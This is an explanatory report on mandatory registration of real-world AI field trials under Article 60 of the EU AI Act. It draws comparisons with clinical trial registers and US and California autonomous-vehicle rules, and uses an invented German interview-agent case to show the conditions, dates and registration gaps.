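# Mandatory registration of real-world AI trials: what it lets regulators see and what it misses

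## Why regulators want field trials of AI on a register

A real-world test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a temporary trial on real people or in real surroundings, which a developer runs before selling the system or putting it into use. Some laws now require developers to enter these tests in an official register before they start. The leading example is Article 60 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, this article has applied to tests of certain systems that the Act treats as high-risk, for instance in hiring or credit. Developers register a test by filing required information about it, but filing does not by itself give them permission to run the test. The idea comes from older fields such as medicine, which has had public registers of clinical trials for decades, and road safety, where American regulators require permits or crash reports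 for experimental vehicles.

A trial of job interviews in the Philippines shows what a real-world test can involve. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to one of three kinds of interview. In about 60% of cases, an AI voice agent named Anna interviewed the applicant by phone. In about 20%, a human recruiter did, and in the remaining 20%, the applicant could choose between the two. Anna disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision.

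Of the applicants assigned to Anna, the AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to Anna were also more likely to start the job and to still hold it a month later. When the firm asked its own recruiters to predict the outcome, 36% expected fewer offers after AI interviews and only 15% expected more.

A laboratory test could have established whether Anna coped with accents and kept to the interview guide, but it would have been much harder to test how recruiters would respond. They gave higher interview scores to people Anna had interviewed than to people they had interviewed themselves, and then relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. Part of the system's effect therefore came from how professionals under time pressure adjusted to it. Applicants also adjust, as in *Better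 Together* (2025), which also used real job openings. The researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four positions to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. Any performance figure for that interview depends on which quarter of the applicants completed it, and paid volunteers in a laboratory would probably have done so in quite different proportions. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian argued that surveys asking whether people use AI are limited as a measure of its impact, and that random assignment in the field is one of the best ways to measure it.

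Field trials are risky for the same reason they are informative, which is that they involve people in real situations. These applicants wanted a job, and four in five of them had no choice of interviewer. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and in 7% of cases the agent had technical difficulties. The trial assigned 40,103 applications to Anna, so even small failure rates affected many people.

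Good average results can also hide the people who lost out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service. Across roughly 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies, the overall figures showed parity but hid disparities by age, salary and combinations of traits. People whom such a system ranks too low have little chance of noticing. The same review warns that the interview trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. A firm that wants to use a similar agent to interview nurses in Germany therefore has good reason to run another test on different people.

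The Philippine trial did leave a public record, because the researchers chose to register it. Jabarian and Henkel's entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), is in the American Economic Association's voluntary register of randomised trials. They filed it on 6 March 2025, two days before the listed start, and it became public on 10 March. The register holds the original analysis plan and a corrected version uploaded on 25 March, when the trial was already running. Several of the main fields, including the one for outcomes, only refer the reader to the plan. The entry was last updated on 15 August 2025, two months after the last applications came in and three days before the date on the results paper, yet its status was still "In development". This is a respectable record for a voluntary register that mainly serves other researchers, but a regulator would need more.

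### Four tools and four questions

Regulators can oversee field tests in four ways, which are often confused in discussions of AI law. Registration gives the authority a list of tests and some facts about each. Authorisation means that a test needs approval from an official, who reads the application and can refuse it. Incident reporting requires the company to tell the authority when something has gone wrong. Inspection lets the authority visit the test or demand data and records, so it does not have to rely on what the company chose to send.

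A law can require companies to report incidents without giving a regulator the power to investigate them. On 6 May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride's automated driving system. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all of them with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes or merge without yielding. Besides the crash reports, finding the defect required an official to notice the pattern in them (cars moving into the path of other vehicles, or hitting objects that partly blocked the lane) and to have the power to pursue it.

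Four questions make it possible to compare regimes that mix these tools in different ways:

- Does the authority know that the test exists?
- Can it judge the risk before the test starts?
- Can it notice harm while the test is running?
- Can it learn the result?

A register is useful only if the authority can act on the entries, which takes legal powers and staff with the time and skill to use them. An agency with nobody to read a worrying entry is in much the same position as one that never received it.

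Registration lets regulators know that a trial exists. Whether it helps them judge the risk depends on what the entry contains, and they learn nothing from it about harm or results unless the law requires the company to update it. The entry for the Philippine trial would have been moderately useful to an official who was watching it. The official would have known of the trial from its third day, but would have had to open the attached plan to judge anything. They would have learned nothing about failed calls, and would have found the results in a research paper rather than in the register.

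### Medicine: keeping results from disappearing

Doctors' original complaint was about the fourth question. Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, compared the evidence on ovarian cancer treatments from published trials with the evidence from registered trials, published or not, and found that they led to different conclusions. A statistician who later worked for Simes explains in StatsChat's *All clinical trial results should be published* (2013) that the published trials seemed to show a substantial survival benefit for a more toxic form of chemotherapy. When the unpublished trials were included, the benefit was small and quite possibly zero, so patients may have accepted harsher side effects for no benefit.

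Researchers decide whether to publish a trial after they know its result, so they can leave a disappointing one unpublished. A register lists trials before their results are known, so the results cannot influence which trials are on it. Anyone who later finds a registered trial without a publication knows that something is missing and whom to ask. Simes therefore proposed an international register of all clinical trials.

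A later paper with the same main title as Simes's, *Publication bias*, pooled four investigations that had followed 997 studies from their start. The odds of publication were almost three times as high for studies with "significant" results as for the rest. For the 200 randomised trials among them, the estimated odds ratio was nearly nine, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about two and forty. Investigators, not journal editors, were responsible for the failure to publish, so fairer journals would not have fixed it.

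Failing to report a trial could also lead to deaths. *Registering clinical trials* describes the case of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. One trial suggested that it increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack, but the trial went unreported for more than a decade. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing drugs of that class, which the article estimates shortened up to 70,000 lives a year in the United States alone. That figure covers the whole class, and nobody can say how many of these people an earlier report would have saved. But a register would at least have shown that the trial had taken place.

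The first American law on trial registration, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, required a public data bank of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, largely so that patients could find a trial to join. The National Library of Medicine opened the data bank in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov.

The push against selective publication came from journals. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, then a group of 11 leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public register. The rule took effect in 2005 and required registration before the first patient enrolled. HCPLive reported that the editors did not require a particular register but wanted open access and some way to validate the data, and that only ClinicalTrials.gov then met their conditions. A company that hoped to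 publish its trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* therefore had to register it before knowing whether the result would be worth publishing there.

Congress followed with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. It required most controlled trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase to be registered within 21 days of the first participant enrolling. It also required summary results to be posted, normally within a year after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome.

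The European Union's clinical trial database began in 2004 as a tool for regulators, who opened part of it to the public in 2011. Under the Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, a sponsor files one application through a single EU portal, which also serves as the register. National authorities and ethics committees assess the application there, and the trial may not start without their authorisation. The sponsor must submit a summary of the results to the same portal within a year of the trial's end.

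In both places, the register was added to a system that already required trials to be approved. A drug company in the United States needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration and approval from an ethics board long before it had to register. ClinicalTrials.gov was meant to ensure that a trial could not disappear from the record once it had begun, not to stop dangerous trials.

### Vehicles: permission from the state, crash reports to Washington

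An experimental car can endanger people who never agreed to take part in the test, so a 2012 California law requires companies to get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. Under draft regulations that California DMV (2026) circulated in January, a company must first test the vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it plans to operate them, and must conclude that it is reasonably safe to go further. It must also show that it could pay five million dollars in damages. The DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, and can later suspend one for the same reason.

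California's current rules date from April 2026. Under these rules, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests first with a safety driver on board, then without a driver, and only then applies for commercial use. Each testing stage requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department accepts a description of how the evidence supports the case, rather than all the evidence, because the full material may be highly technical and voluminous.

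Permit holders must also report regularly to the department. For years the best-known report was the disengagement report, a yearly count of the times a test vehicle's automated driving was switched off. The 2026 rules abolish it because the department believes the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety, since they mixed routine or precautionary takeovers with real malfunctions. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, vehicles immobilized in traffic and miles driven. The department may also request information about particular incidents, and it can limit a fleet's size, area or speed without withdrawing the permit.

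The federal government took a much narrower route. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes, but not to announce tests or wait for approval. The version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that steers and brakes under a human's supervision, and it expressly includes prototypes. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies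 may claim confidentiality only for the name of the system version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

The agency collected crash reports before 2021, but they were of little use for this purpose. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the older reports arrived quarterly, did not identify vehicles with automated driving, and covered deaths only where a third party had already claimed or alleged a defect. The order fixed these faults but leaves another gap. Since the 2025 amendment, a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly statement confirming that. A lack of reports can therefore mean that its cars drove many miles without a crash or that they did not drive at all. California can tell which, because it issues the permits and receives mileage figures.

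### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Regulators may not know where AI systems are being used, which is a stronger reason for registers in AI than it was in medicine or road safety. A test car is visible on the street, but software that ranks job applicants runs inside a company, and the applicants may never hear of it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made this point in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* about the EU database that the European Commission had proposed for high-risk systems, though they were writing about systems on the market or in use, not tests. Without the database, market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, would find it hard to locate unlawful AI because they depend mainly on what companies notify. A public database would also let outsiders, presumably journalists and civil society groups, help with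 the search. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it would be particularly valuable for systems that companies build for their own use, such as hiring tools, and expected firms to resist disclosure by invoking trade secrets.

But they argued that a journalist or applicant who found something wrong in the database could do little about it, because the draft gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain to the authority. Article 85 of the final Act partly meets this objection by allowing anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority.

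The argument seems at least as strong for tests as for products. A product needs customers, so it leaves brochures, contracts and invoices behind, whereas a six-week pilot can end without leaving anything an outsider could find. For the same reason, the concern about selective reporting in medicine applies well here. A vendor will put a hiring tool's pilot results in its sales material if they are good, but has a strong reason to withhold them if they are bad. It is hard to measure how often this happens because, as Simes identified, nobody can count the missing results without a list of the tests that began.

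AI trials can also expose people who did not volunteer, and in this respect they resemble vehicle tests on public roads more than drug trials. A patient in a drug trial normally signs a consent form, but a pedestrian near a test vehicle does not, so the federal order treats an injury outside the vehicle as seriously as one inside it. Job applicants fall somewhere in between. They know they have applied, and the firm may tell them they are speaking to a machine, but they have little power to negotiate.

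The analogy with drug trials is weaker in other respects. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but an AI developer can replace the model halfway through a test, often for the good reason that it has found a fault. The register entry then describes a system that is no longer being tested. NHTSA cites over-the-air software updates to cars as one reason for wanting monthly rather than quarterly reports. California's driverless permits set operating limits, and a company needs approval before it moves to a new area or type of road, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Similar limits could work for AI tests and would be less tedious than a new filing for every software version, but they would miss an update that changes how the system behaves within them. The draft AI Act had a comparable weakness. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that a system that goes on learning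 within bounds its provider set in advance would not count as substantially modified, and they doubted that this was right.

Field trials of AI also lack the fixed dose of a drug trial, which specifies how many milligrams each patient takes and how often. In the Philippine trial, the AI interview's effect on an applicant depended on how a particular recruiter interpreted the transcript, and recruiters weighed AI interviews differently from their own. A register entry that gives the number of participants and the system's purpose doesn't show how much the system affects each person, and the developer may not know this before the test starts.

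Drug trials also need an ethics committee's approval by law. The interview trial had approval from one at the University of Chicago, where Jabarian works. A company that ran the same trial without a university partner would not have such a committee by default. So the people running a register of AI tests cannot assume, as those running ClinicalTrials.gov could, that someone independent has already reviewed the risks to participants.

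Journal editors also lack the influence over AI companies that they had over drug companies, which registered their trials in 2005 because they wanted to publish in good journals. A seller of recruitment software can do without the journals, so a duty to register its tests has to come from legislation.

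## How the EU rule works, from testing plan to register entry

EU law sets eleven conditions for a real-world test, including registration, according to *Article 60* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the amended text. The developer also needs the authority's approval and, in most cases, the consent of the people involved.

The AI Act mostly does not apply to research and development before a system is sold or put into use, but Article 2(8), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, brings real-world tests under the Act. A test that meets all the conditions in Article 60 does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The developer can therefore try an unfinished system on real people before it satisfies the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, presents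 this as a benefit. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers can test in the real world without joining a regulatory sandbox, which is a controlled programme set up by an authority.

An invented example shows what the conditions involve. Brückner Talent, a company in Leipzig, has built Linde, a voice agent that interviews applicants for nursing jobs by phone, much as Anna did in the Philippines. Before selling Linde, Brückner wants to try it with two employers, Elbaue Hospitals and Morgenrain Care Homes, starting on 1 March 2027. Brückner is the provider (strictly, the "prospective provider", since Linde is not yet on sale), and the two employers are the deployers. Hiring is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses.

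Brückner licenses Linde's language model from another company, so the German market surveillance authority supervises Linde. If Brückner had developed the model itself, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise Linde instead. This division comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

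### From the testing plan to approval

Brückner starts by writing the testing plan. The Act defines this as a document describing the test's objectives, its method, the places, people and period it covers, and how the company will monitor, organise and conduct it. Brückner's plan might run to forty pages. It would describe how the company plans to randomly assign about 1,800 applicants to Linde or a human interviewer and compare how many in each group receive a job offer. It would also contain the interview questions, the scoring method, checks for whether results differ by age or first language, and the rate of failed calls at which Brückner would stop the test.

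Several other conditions take work before the test can start. Brückner has to sign an agreement with both employers setting out who is responsible for what, and tell them everything relevant to their decision to take part. Brückner and the employers each need qualified staff with the authority to oversee the test. If Brückner sends recordings to servers outside the EU, it needs legal safeguards for the transfer. A company based outside the EU would need a legal representative in the EU. Applicants who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection. For a voice agent, this would presumably include another kind of interview for people with impaired hearing or speech.

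Article 60 keeps any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one, so the market surveillance authority may be the only outside body to consider the risks to applicants.

Brückner submits its plan on 11 January 2027. The authority must approve both the plan and the test, but if it has not answered within 30 days, by 10 February, the law treats both as approved. This tacit approval means Brückner could lawfully start with a plan that no official has opened.

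Under an awkwardly worded exception, the test still needs an authorisation where national law "does not provide for a tacit approval". In a country that expressly rules out tacit approval, Brückner would have to wait for an answer. But a national law that never mentions tacit approval doesn't provide for it either. Read literally, the exception would cover every country that has not legislated on the point, and silence would count as approval only where national law provided for it. A cautious company would ask the authority, well before the thirtieth day, which reading it follows.

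### Running and ending the test

Brückner must also register the test before the first interview. Article 60 does not specify whether registration comes before or after the authority approves the plan, but an entry that summarises an approved plan is less likely to need correcting.

The next condition is informed consent. The Philippine trial would probably have failed it, because four in five applicants had no choice of interviewer. Brückner would have to ask applicants for consent first and then randomise only among those who agree. This protects applicants, but Brückner would learn little about how unwilling applicants would react once an employer made the tool compulsory.

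Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they can ask the company to delete their data immediately and permanently. In practice, Brückner has to keep human interviewers available throughout the test. Withdrawal does not affect what the company has already done.

Recruiters may also need to consent. The Act defines a subject of a test as a natural person who participates in it, and the Philippine results depended heavily on how recruiters read the AI's interviews. Elbaue's recruiters will participate in much the same way, so Brückner would be wise to ask for their consent too.

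Law enforcement bodies can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to an initial limit of six months, which for Brückner ends on 31 August 2027. The company can extend the test by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The extension doesn't need a new approval, so a test that the authority approved by not responding in February 2027 could run until the end of February 2028.

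It must also be possible to disregard Linde's outputs and to reverse them effectively. A recruiter can easily ignore a score, but reversing its effect is much harder in hiring. If a low score leads a recruiter to turn down a nurse and the hospital then fills the post, it can no longer give her that job. Brückner could deal with this by having a recruiter listen to the recording before each rejection, and by offering a second interview while the vacancy is still open. But these precautions make the test less like ordinary use, and if hospitals drop them after buying the tool, the test will have understated its error rate.

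While the test runs, the authority can inspect it and Brückner has to report serious incidents. The company is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage the test causes. It must notify the authority when the test ends or if it suspends the test, and must also report the "final outcomes". Article 60 sets no deadline or format for reporting the outcomes, so a detailed statistical report and a one-page letter might both be acceptable.

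### The register entry

The register entry is a separate and much shorter document. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IX* lists the five items that it must contain, and Brückner might fill them in like this:

| Item in Annex IX | Brückner's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. A Union-wide unique single identification number for the test | RWT-2027-00418 (an invented format) |
| 2. Who the provider (or prospective provider) and the deployers are, and how to contact them | Brückner Talent GmbH, Leipzig, with the address, email and telephone number of its compliance officer. Deployers: Elbaue Hospitals and Morgenrain Care Homes, with a contact for each. |
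| 3. A brief description of the AI system, its intended purpose and other information needed to identify it | Linde, version 2.3. A voice agent that interviews applicants for nursing posts by telephone in German, then produces a transcript and scores on six criteria. It is intended to help recruiters decide whom to invite to a second interview. It uses a language model licensed from another company. |
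| 4. A summary of the main characteristics of the testing plan | About 1,800 consenting applicants at eleven sites in Saxony, 1 March to 31 August 2027. Random assignment to Linde or a human interviewer. Recruiters review all interviews and make all decisions. Main measure: share of applicants who receive a job offer. Monthly checks for differences by age, sex and first language. |
| 5. Information on the suspension or termination of the test | None at the time of filing. (Brückner would later add: "Test ended on 31 August 2027.") |

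This entry is fairly detailed. Annex IX requires a "brief" description and a summary of the plan's "main characteristics", so Brückner could probably leave out the main measure and the checks for differences between groups. It must keep the information up to date, but the annex sets no deadline for updates. If Brückner replaced version 2.3 with version 2.4 in May, it would have to change an entry that named the version, but not one that listed only "Linde", which would still be accurate.

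Brückner sends the testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test takes place. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, which covers the EU database, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read the register entry, but the public can read it only if the provider consents.

The German official who handles the case already has the forty-page plan on file, so the half-page register entry summarizing it adds almost nothing. The entry might still be useful if nobody read the plan during the 30 days, since an official can read a list of half-page entries much faster than the full plans.

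The entry matters more to an authority that never received the plan. If Brückner proposed a similar trial in Kraków the following year, a Polish official could find the German entry, see whether the company stopped that test early, and call the German authority to ask why. Without a shared register, the official would depend on Brückner to mention the German test. But the entry would not include the test's final outcomes, because Article 60 only requires a company to report them to the authority in the country of the test, and Annex IX has no item for them.

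### Which dates apply

Brückner wants to start in March 2027, when only some of the Act's rules on high-risk systems will apply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), left that date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, accordingly lists Article 60 as applicable since 2 August 2026. Article 60 covers Annex III systems and, since the Omnibus amended it, AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

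The Omnibus did postpone the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and most of the duties of their providers and deployers. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
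|---|---|
| Article 60: real-world tests outside sandboxes, including their registration | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 71: the EU database | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 49: registration of high-risk systems before sale or use | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
| Classification, requirements and main duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

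Article 60 regulates tests of high-risk AI systems, but the rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Brückner's lawyers could argue that Linde is not yet legally a high-risk system, and that the company can therefore run its test in March without a plan, an approval or a register entry.

At least one public body seems to reason similarly about a related duty. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the duty to report serious incidents applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, although the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing that duty. It presumably reasons that a duty attached to high-risk systems cannot take effect before there are any.

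The argument for applying Article 60 now seems stronger, though not conclusive. The article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can check whether hiring is on that list without using the classification rule. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, also rewrote the article's opening paragraphs in the Omnibus. They changed application dates in the same law and could easily have postponed Article 60, but didn't. The Act also defines real-world testing partly as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, which companies need to do before those requirements take effect.

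The closest thing to an official answer is the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI Act Service Desk. It gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for "measures in support of innovation", the title of the chapter that contains Article 60, and 2 December 2027 for the obligations on Annex III systems. Elsewhere it includes registering a system in the EU database among the obligations of high-risk providers. Together, these answers suggest that developers must register tests now but need not register finished products until December 2027. However, the Commission does not say this explicitly, and the page mentions neither Article 49 nor the registration of tests. The page's exact wording is also weak evidence, because it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market, a date that the Omnibus replaced.

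It is less clear when Article 49 applies than when Article 60 does. The Omnibus did not change the section that contains Article 49, the fifth in the chapter on high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, a report for the news outlet Euractiv, also tentatively concluded that companies might still have had to register by that date because the Omnibus did not move the article. The uncertainty affects Brückner only when it starts selling Linde, because Article 60 itself requires registration of an ordinary hiring test.

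The gap between the dates also weakens the incentive to follow Article 60. Normally, a company that meets the conditions gains the right to use a system that does not yet satisfy the high-risk requirements. Those requirements do not apply to any hiring tool until December 2027, so until then the right is worth very little. Brückner could skip the test and start selling Linde in March 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) Data protection and employment law would still apply, but a company that tests first would take on more duties under the AI Act than one that goes straight to market.

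These dates appear settled for now. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

### The state of the register in December 2026

Brückner may have to register its test before there is a working register. Article 71 requires the Commission to set up and maintain the EU database, but Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027. Brückner's test could be over by then.

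A version of the database is already online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes it as the official database under Article 71, but in late August 2026 the page was still labelled "POC", which normally stands for "proof of concept".

The contents also looked like test data. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, which lists the site's registered systems, included a "CY HRAI SYSTEM" from a provider called "High Risk Test CY", described as "TESTING DATA". Another system, supposedly for education, was described as "ABC". The European Commission's *Deployments*, which then had 22 entries, showed an organisation named "HRAIS DEPLOYER1" using a hiring tool called "Top AI Candidate Selection Manager". The Commission also listed 18 providers there, including an "AI Bias Provider" whose website was that of Spain's AI supervision agency. Some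 entries may be real, but nobody could use these lists to learn which high-risk systems are in use in Europe.

The trial site also does not seem ready for tests. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database explains how providers register systems and how public bodies register their use of them, but does not mention real-world tests. To register a system, the provider needs a copy of its EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the finished system meets the Act's requirements. Brückner will not have one for Linde, since it is running the test partly to find out whether Linde meets them, so tests need a separate form.

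The database was probably still a trial version in early December 2026. This is an inference from its state in August and from Henning's report, as there seems to be no later news of a launch.

Article 60 permits a test only if the company has registered it with a Union-wide identification number. If the database still cannot issue these numbers by March, then on a strict reading no company could lawfully test a hiring tool, and the Act offers Brückner no way around this. Authorities seem unlikely to insist on that reading, because the Commission caused the delay and lawmakers wanted to encourage testing. There appears to be no official guidance on this situation. Brückner's safest course would be to send the Annex IX information to the German authority along with the plan, ask for written confirmation that this is enough for now, and register properly when it can. The test would then be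 on file in Germany, but an official in Poland would have no shared list to find it in.

The rules on testing plans are in a similar state. Article 60 requires the Commission to specify the plan's detailed elements in an implementing act (a set of detailed rules the Commission adopts under an existing law), but sets no deadline. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February on an internal Commission document that ranked such rules for the year. The priorities included procedures for general-purpose AI models, regulatory sandboxes and the AI Office's market surveillance role, while several other sets of rules had been postponed. It is unclear whether the act on testing plans was among those postponed, or whether the Commission has adopted it since. Without it, Brückner has only the Act's one-sentence definition to work from, and two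 national authorities could reasonably expect different plans.

It is also unknown whether any company has registered a real-world test under Article 60. Entries are closed to the public by default, so their absence from the trial site's public lists doesn't show that no tests have been registered. The Commission could publish a count without naming any company, but no count seems to be available.

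Whether any other jurisdiction requires developers to register AI field trials as such, and not only tests of vehicles, is uncertain too.

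## Which tests fall outside the duty to register

Even a fully working database would list only the tests the law requires developers to enter. Linde, the invented interview agent, is an easy case, because hiring is on the Annex III list and Brückner plans a trial with a start date, an end date and a control group. Many field trials are less clearly defined. Some developers don't see their work as a test, and others test products for which the Act has no clear registration rule.

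### What the Act counts as a real-world test

Article 3(57), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines a real-world test as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The tester must also aim to gather "reliable and robust data" and to verify that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Because the definition refers to a test's aim, a company that only wants to know whether its tool saves recruiters time could argue that it isn't verifying compliance with anything, so its pilot is not a real-world test in the Act's sense. If this argument succeeded, the pilot would escape the Act before launch, because Article 2(8) keeps only real-world tests within the Act at that stage. Companies could then avoid regulation by testing less carefully.

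The argument probably fails. The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends once a company puts a system into service, which the Act defines as supplying it for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the company's own use. If Elbaue Hospitals interviews real nurses with Linde, Brückner has supplied Linde for first use. The only exceptions are trials that meet all the conditions of Article 60 or take place in a regulatory sandbox. So a pilot with real applicants is either a regulated test or an ordinary product launch. But a launch brings few duties under the Act before December 2027, so losing this argument now would have little effect on a company.

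Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An interview agent that a university built for one experiment and then shelved might qualify. The agent in the Philippine trial probably would not have, since a commercial recruiter was using it to fill jobs. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, thinks the research exemptions exclude "all but the least commercial R&D efforts". In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that companies needed guidance on both exemptions, particularly for medicines and medical devices, and promised to treat this as a priority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 2(8).

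### Silent runs, A/B tests and betas

Suppose Linde scores applicants from human interviews at Elbaue for two months, but nobody at the hospital sees the scores. Brückner later compares them with the recruiters' decisions. This silent run is temporary and uses real interviews, but it doesn't serve Linde's intended purpose, which is to help recruiters decide. It therefore seems not to be a real-world test, though an authority could reasonably disagree because a live interview is not really a "simulated environment". If Brückner instead scored last year's recordings in its own office, the case for calling this laboratory work would be much stronger.

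Little is lost if silent runs stay off the register, because the score doesn't affect any applicant's prospects (and data protection law still applies to the recordings). That changes once a recruiter can see the score. Changing one setting might be enough to display it, and the authority would have no way of knowing.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Most such tests happen after launch, whereas Article 60 covers tests "at any time before the placing on the market". If Brückner is already selling Linde and tries a new scoring rule on half of its customers' applicants, Article 60 does not cover the experiment. It might apply if the new rule were a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But a new scoring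 rule could determine which nurses get a second interview without being a substantial modification. Brückner therefore needs a plan, an approval and a register entry to try Linde on 1,800 people before launch, but may need none of these to test a new scoring rule on 50,000 people a year later.

A guide from the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence lists staged rollouts and A/B tests with real users among the activities Article 60 covers. The list seems to refer only to versions not yet on sale, and for those it is plausible.

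Gradual rollouts mostly count as launches. The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a system becomes available on the EU market, so a company that starts with 5% of its customers does this when it supplies the first of them. According to a recital of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union, the exemption for systems already on the market covers every later unit of the same type and model, provided the company lawfully supplied at least one unit before the deadline. If Brückner sold Linde to a single care home in November 2027, it could go on selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. A registered test in the same care home would not count as placing Linde on the market, so it would not qualify it for the exemption. Until December 2027, this gives a company that could describe a pilot as either a test or a launch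 a good reason to call it a launch.

Calling a release a "beta" has no legal effect. A company that supplies a system commercially makes it available on the market, even if it charges nothing. An open beta with no end date is therefore a product on the market. A closed beta with twenty employers over three months looks much more like a real-world test, but it must meet Article 60's conditions to be treated as one.

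The same applies to use inside the developer's own company. If Brückner uses Linde to interview candidates for its own sales team, it is either putting Linde into service for its own use or running a test, depending on whether it meets the conditions. If employees play the applicants, the exercise is a simulation because nobody's job is at stake. The law is fairly clear here but would be hard to enforce, because there is no customer or contract through which an outsider might learn of the trial.

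### When the developer decides that its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Linde scores how well applicants perform in interviews, which looks like profiling, so Brückner could not use the exception for Linde.

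But suppose Brückner also develops Linde Notes, which transcribes interviews held by human recruiters and sorts the answers under headings, without scoring them. Brückner could reasonably call this a narrow procedural task, and so not high-risk. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so the trial of Linde Notes would need no register entry. The trial could still harm applicants, for example if the transcripts garble the answers of nurses with strong foreign accents and the recruiter relies on them a week later.

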